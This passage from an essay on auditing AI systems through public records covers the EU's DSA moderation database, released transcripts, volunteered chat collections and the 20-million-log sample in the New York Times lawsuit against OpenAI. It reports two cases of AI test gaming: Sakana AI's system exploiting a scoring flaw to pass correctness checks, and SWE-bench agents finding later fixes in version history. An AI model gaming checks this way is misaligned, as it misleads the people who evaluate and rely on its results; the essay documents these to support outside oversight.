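| Public records with some content redacted | Yes | Only by the remaining fields | With a second record to compare | Rarely | Yes, from earlier copies |
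| Published aggregates, such as totals and rates | No | No | Only if totals conflict | No | Only in the totals |
| Vetted access, in which approved outsiders read private records | Those outsiders can | Those outsiders can | With a second record to compare | If the terms let them run the system | If they keep a copy or a hash |
| Public checkpoint over a private log | No | No | No | No | Yes, once somebody sees the log |

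A public checkpoint lets outsiders check the least, but it costs almost nothing and reveals nothing about customers. It is most useful when combined with other measures. If shop A publishes a hash of its log with each night's refund total, a later auditor can check the total against the log as it stood that night. Zhang designed PunkGo, the recorder for agents on personal computers, so that it can export such hashes. Posting each hash in a single place that everybody reads would stop an operator from showing different histories to different people.

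### The EU's register of moderation decisions

The largest working example of a public log with a common schema comes from social media. Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a platform that removes or restricts access to a user's post must explain why in a "statement of reasons", according to the European Commission's *DSA brings transparency*. Online platforms must also send the statement, without personal data, to the public DSA Transparency Database. Software makes many of these decisions, so the database is partly a log of deployed AI systems.

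The schema's 35 attributes include the type of restriction, the law or house rule behind it, and the part software played. Brandes notes that every published statement includes the platform's name and whether the decision was automated. Other attributes are optional. Platforms said explicitly that they did not consider the content illegal in only five of the 25 statements in Brandes' sample.

The database is a redacted record that lists individual decisions but omits the posts. A researcher can count how many posts a platform removed as hate speech in a week, but cannot judge whether any of them was hate speech. The user who wrote a post can judge that, but sees only the decision about that post. Counting takes some effort for older periods because, under the European Commission's *Data Retention Policy* (2024), statements leave the search page after 180 days and remain only in daily data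 files.

Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, analysed the 353.12 million records that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the first 100 days, or about 41 a second. They also compared the records with the periodic transparency reports that the DSA separately requires from platforms. A remarkable share of the data was inconsistent, and X (formerly Twitter) had the most inconsistencies. The platforms followed the database's structure only in part, and the structure was partly unsuited to what they had to report.

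*Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) describes some of the errors. Facebook and Instagram described extensive fully automated moderation in their reports, yet entered no fully automated decisions in the database. A regulator who relied on the database alone would have concluded that people took part in every decision on both platforms. Snapchat recorded notices from "Trusted Flaggers", an official role under the DSA, before the EU had established that role, apparently because it confused the role with its own programme of the same name.

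The reports are also unreliable as a standard. *From Reports to Reality* (2025) found category totals in Instagram's data that did not match their subtotals, and inconsistent definitions of automated and manual decisions. Instagram had also put many removals under labels such as "Other Illegal Content", without specifying whether the content broke a national law or its own terms.

These audits succeeded because each platform had to describe the same decisions twice. If the two descriptions contradict each other, at least one is wrong or they use different definitions, but an outsider cannot tell which without the platform's internal logs. Agreement between the descriptions would be much weaker evidence that they are accurate, because the same company wrote both.

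*When Transparency Falls Short* (2026), an audit of moderation around an election, cites earlier work in which platforms formally met the legal requirements but left out many informative optional details. Reluctance to disclose is one possible explanation. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) offers another for one common practice, the use of catch-all categories. It compared the database's categories with platforms' terms and conditions and found that the two partly concern different subjects. The categories also overlap, so a moderator may have several plausible options for one rule. The overlap is visible in the published schema, but the finer patterns depend on a classifier that agreed only modestly with a single human annotator. The study cannot establish how much of the problem comes from the schema and how much from the platforms.

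The EU has since revised the rules, and from 1 July 2025 transparency reports have had to use a standard format, content and reporting period, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reporting rules under the Digital Services Act now in effect* (2025). The Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under DSA bring enhanced clarity* adds that the database's categories and keywords now match those in the reports. Outsiders can therefore check the reports against the database on a large scale, and the Commission says platforms are now easy to compare on subjects such as scams.

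That last claim needs evidence. When *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) set out to test the revision, nobody had yet measured whether it had made platforms more comparable or removed the old inconsistencies. Matching labels will expose arithmetic errors and contradictions, but they will not stop two platforms from filing the same kind of post under different headings.

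### Corrections from released transcripts

Researchers can challenge much more of an operator's account when they have the content as well as the labels. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced an AI system that wrote code for graphics chips, and said this code ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard versions. The company also released the code, and outsiders who ran one of the programs found that it was about three times slower than the standard version. The system had exploited a flaw in the scoring software that let some programs pass the correctness check without doing the required computation. Sakana acknowledged the error and revised its claims. Nobody outside the company could have reproduced the test if Sakana had published only a table of speeds.

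The second correction came from reading transcripts. Teams that submit results to SWE-bench, the collection of software faults mentioned earlier, publish their agents' trajectories. In September 2025, a researcher at Meta pointed out that some agents had searched the project's version history and found the later change that fixed the fault they were working on. The benchmark had counted these runs as successes, and only the commands in the trajectories showed where the agents had found the answer. The benchmark's maintainers said the problem affected a tiny fraction of runs, and they closed the loophole. Because the other trajectories were also public, outsiders could look for more cases instead of relying on that estimate.

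Releasing records also lets others find labelling mistakes. The Deepchecks team could find faults in TRAIL's human labels because both the traces and the labels were available.

All three corrections concern tests in which no customer's privacy was at risk and the developers had chosen to publish. The attack on Hugging Face also took place during a test, but OpenAI allowed the investigators to publish only thirty verbatim extracts. Readers therefore cannot reclassify the agents' behaviour themselves.

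### Conversations from volunteers

The main public evidence of ordinary use comes from collections of chats that people agreed to share. From 2023, WildChat offered free access to ChatGPT through a public website to users who agreed to have their conversations collected and released. The first full release contained about one million conversations. Anyone can read them, sort them into new categories and check another researcher's labels, none of which is possible with the summaries that AI companies publish.

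Public logs are limited by who volunteers for them. The website was on Hugging Face, which mostly attracts people who work with AI. Free access appealed to people who would not pay for a subscription, and not needing an account appealed to those who wanted anonymity, including some who wanted sexual or otherwise forbidden content. People with confidential work had good reason not to use it.

A larger collection does not correct this bias. Suppose programmers are 10% of a service's users but half of the volunteers, and everyone chats equally often. If 60% of programmers' conversations are about code, compared with 5% of everyone else's, code makes up about 10% of all conversations but 33% of the volunteered ones. An analyst could adjust for the difference if the collection recorded each person's occupation, but WildChat does not.

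A collection of conversations volunteered by users is good evidence that a model can behave in a certain way, because one verified conversation is enough to establish that. But an outsider who wants to know how often the model behaves that way with other users needs a random sample of the operator's own logs, because volunteered conversations are poor evidence of frequency.

### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

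The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other publishers later joined the litigation. They say OpenAI copied their articles to train its models and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduces them. OpenAI had publicly called such reproduction "a rare bug", but only OpenAI had the records to test how often it happened.

Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) describes how OpenAI and the publishers agreed on a sample of 20 million conversations. The publishers asked for 120 million of the tens of billions that OpenAI keeps. OpenAI offered 20 million with personal details removed, and the publishers accepted while reserving the right to ask for more. In October 2025, OpenAI proposed instead to search the 20 million itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. On 7 November, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered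 it to produce the whole sample.

OpenAI objected mainly on privacy grounds, since nearly all the people in the sample had nothing to do with the case. In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) asked Wang to cancel the order and have the parties discuss how to narrow the logs to relevant ones. The publishers replied that privacy was a pretext for withholding evidence (News Plaintiffs, 2025). Wang accepted that users' privacy interests were sincere but found three safeguards sufficient: the sample's small size, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting how the parties may use the material.

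Wang also held that conversations without any copied article could be relevant to OpenAI's defence of fair use, a US rule that permits some copying without permission. Testing any claim that copying is rare also requires counting these conversations. Data Privacy and Security Insider adds that if OpenAI ran the search, it would control the search tool and the definition of a match, so the publishers could argue that they could not check whether the results were complete.

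District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. The ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes his finding that Wang's rulings were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". That standard is deferential, so the decision does not establish that handing over the full sample was the best way to balance privacy against proof. But Stein did reject the argument that a court must choose the least burdensome method.

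#### What the redactions removed

By then OpenAI had handed over a first version, on 15 December. According to the News Plaintiffs (2026), OpenAI had used an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions, an average of about 950 per conversation. OpenAI described the redactions as "intentionally robust", but Wang called the result "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January, a week before the period for gathering facts ended. The publishers complain that this version still hides many of their names and web addresses, which they need to find their articles.

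OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says that the company complied with the order, masked personal information, and set up controls to prevent the Times from copying or printing irrelevant material. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* questions whether anonymised chats stay private, and argues that a targeted set would have protected users much better. The law firm Anderson Kill also says it is unclear how well the process worked.

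The publishers had trouble with the schema too. They quote OpenAI as saying it had no documentation explaining all the fields in its conversation logs. If so, even a complete, unredacted sample would have left them guessing at what some entries meant.

#### What the sample can still show

In July 2026, the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI. They allege that it kept deleting logs after Wang ordered it in May 2025 to preserve them, and that it had to replace about 10% of the conversations chosen for the sample. They attribute the loss of 5% of the sample to deletions and of 731,402 conversations to a processing error, though these add up to nearer 9%. They also say the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had fetched web pages to answer a question, the kind most likely to draw on current news.

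These are one side's allegations, but they show how much missing records can weaken a sample as evidence. If a search of 20 million randomly chosen conversations found no copied articles, the true rate would be below about 1 in 7 million by the 3/n rule. If 5% of the chosen conversations had disappeared before the search, the sample alone could not rule out a rate of up to 5%. A rate that high is implausible, but anyone using the sample to prove that copying is rare has to explain why the missing conversations were like the others. The sample also excludes temporary chats, chats that users deleted and business customers' chats, as Anderson Kill points out, so it can't be used to estimate how often copying occurs in those.

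The publishers also allege that OpenAI told the court it could not readily search its logs, even though it had already built tools to do so. They say it held 78 million conversations with personal details already removed. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million older logs, from before it installed a filter to block reproduction of protected text. OpenAI had objected that the older data was unrepresentative and irrelevant.

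The publishers want the court to find that the logs would have shown substantial copying. When electronic records are lost, US federal rules let a court presume that they were unfavourable to the party that lost them only if that party intended to deprive its opponent of them. OpenAI opposed the request for penalties in August. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that the publishers want to avoid having to prove their case, and its claim that it spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on disclosure. OpenAI also says that the Times secretly deleted evidence of the newspaper's own use of OpenAI's models. Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reports that on 2 November 2026 the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, which could decide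 some or all of the case without a trial.

The conversations are not public, whatever the court decides. The parties' lawyers and experts can challenge each other's counts, but other people see only what appears in court filings. Much of the testimony about OpenAI's searches is redacted in the public copy of the publishers' motion.

### The case against publication

**Re-identification** is the most serious objection to publishing conversations. In 2006, AOL released about 20 million search queries from some 650,000 users, with names replaced by numbers. Reporters at The New York Times soon identified one woman in Georgia from her searches. Conversations with AI systems usually reveal more than search queries. Researchers led by Niloofar Mireshghallah found personal details in about half of the translation requests they studied in WildChat, presumably because people paste in whole letters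 and documents.

Redaction only partly answers the privacy objection. Heavy redaction can destroy the evidence, as the first version of the ChatGPT sample shows, while light redaction leaves clues that could identify the speaker. Delaying publication does not help either, since a medical history is still private after five years. Vetted access answers the objection better, because a few accountable people can read the full text without releasing it.

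The DSA offers a model for choosing those people. eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments on the DSA* describes rules from July 2025 under which researchers can obtain internal data from very large platforms and search engines to study risks to society. They must belong to a research institution, be independent of commercial interests, meet privacy and security standards, and commit to publishing their findings. National regulators vet the applicants, which is an important advantage over the Hugging Face inquiry, where the company under investigation decided whom to invite. Other readers still have to trust the vetted researchers' classifications, so it helps if more than one team can see the same data.

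Trade secrets raise a different problem, because the operator that owns the secret also has a motive to hide embarrassing material. A shop's AI assistant may have instructions that took months to write, and a full trace would reveal them to competitors. The operator can redact them and state a reason for each redaction, so that readers know how much is missing and an independent person can check whether the reason is genuine. Without that check, a company could hide an embarrassing instruction by labelling it "commercially sensitive". Giving vetted people access under a duty of confidentiality also works, and courts have long done this with business records.

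Delaying publication is most useful against security risks. A transcript of a successful attack may contain working passwords and details of a flaw that other systems share. Security researchers commonly give a software maker about 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing the details, and an operator could release its traces on a similar schedule. If nobody knows how to repair a weakness, such as a reliable way of getting round a model's safeguards, the operator may have to redact the passage describing it indefinitely. Neither case justifies withholding the date of the attack or the number of people affected.

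The fourth objection is **gaming**. Once companies know which fields the public will compare, they have a reason to improve the entries instead of the system. If newspapers ranked shops by the share of refunds marked "approved", a shop could have its software approve everything. Keeping the fields secret would defeat the purpose of a common schema, and publishing the same entries later would not prevent gaming. A better defence is for vetted auditors to pick entries at random, without notice, and compare them with full traces and outside records. For example, an auditor could check 200 refunds against the payment company's ledger without the shop knowing in advance which ones.

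**Deterrence** is the hardest problem to solve while still publishing in any form. An engineer who knows that a candid report of a near miss will appear in a newspaper may not write it. A company may also record less if it is forced to publish.

NASA has run the US Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976 for the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others use it to report unsafe events confidentially, including their own mistakes. NASA removes identifying details before adding a report to a public database. The FAA generally may not use the reports to punish anyone, with exceptions for accidents and crimes. It will also usually waive the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The system depends on NASA having no power to punish anybody, so a similar one for AI would need to be run by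 someone other than the regulator or the developers.

The scheme's anonymity would be difficult to copy for the most capable AI models. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, so an account of a bad landing seldom identifies its author once NASA has removed the identifying details. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so a report of an unusual failure might reveal the company, and perhaps the team, to anybody in the industry. The scheme would probably work better for the thousands of organisations that use AI systems, where many people see similar failures.

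Confidential reports also give outsiders little power to challenge a particular operator. NASA warns that the number of reports does not show how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary. Readers also cannot match a report to a company's log once the identifying details have been removed. A confidential scheme could reveal that shop assistants sometimes send the same refund twice, but somebody would still need shop A's records to dispute its figure of 98%.
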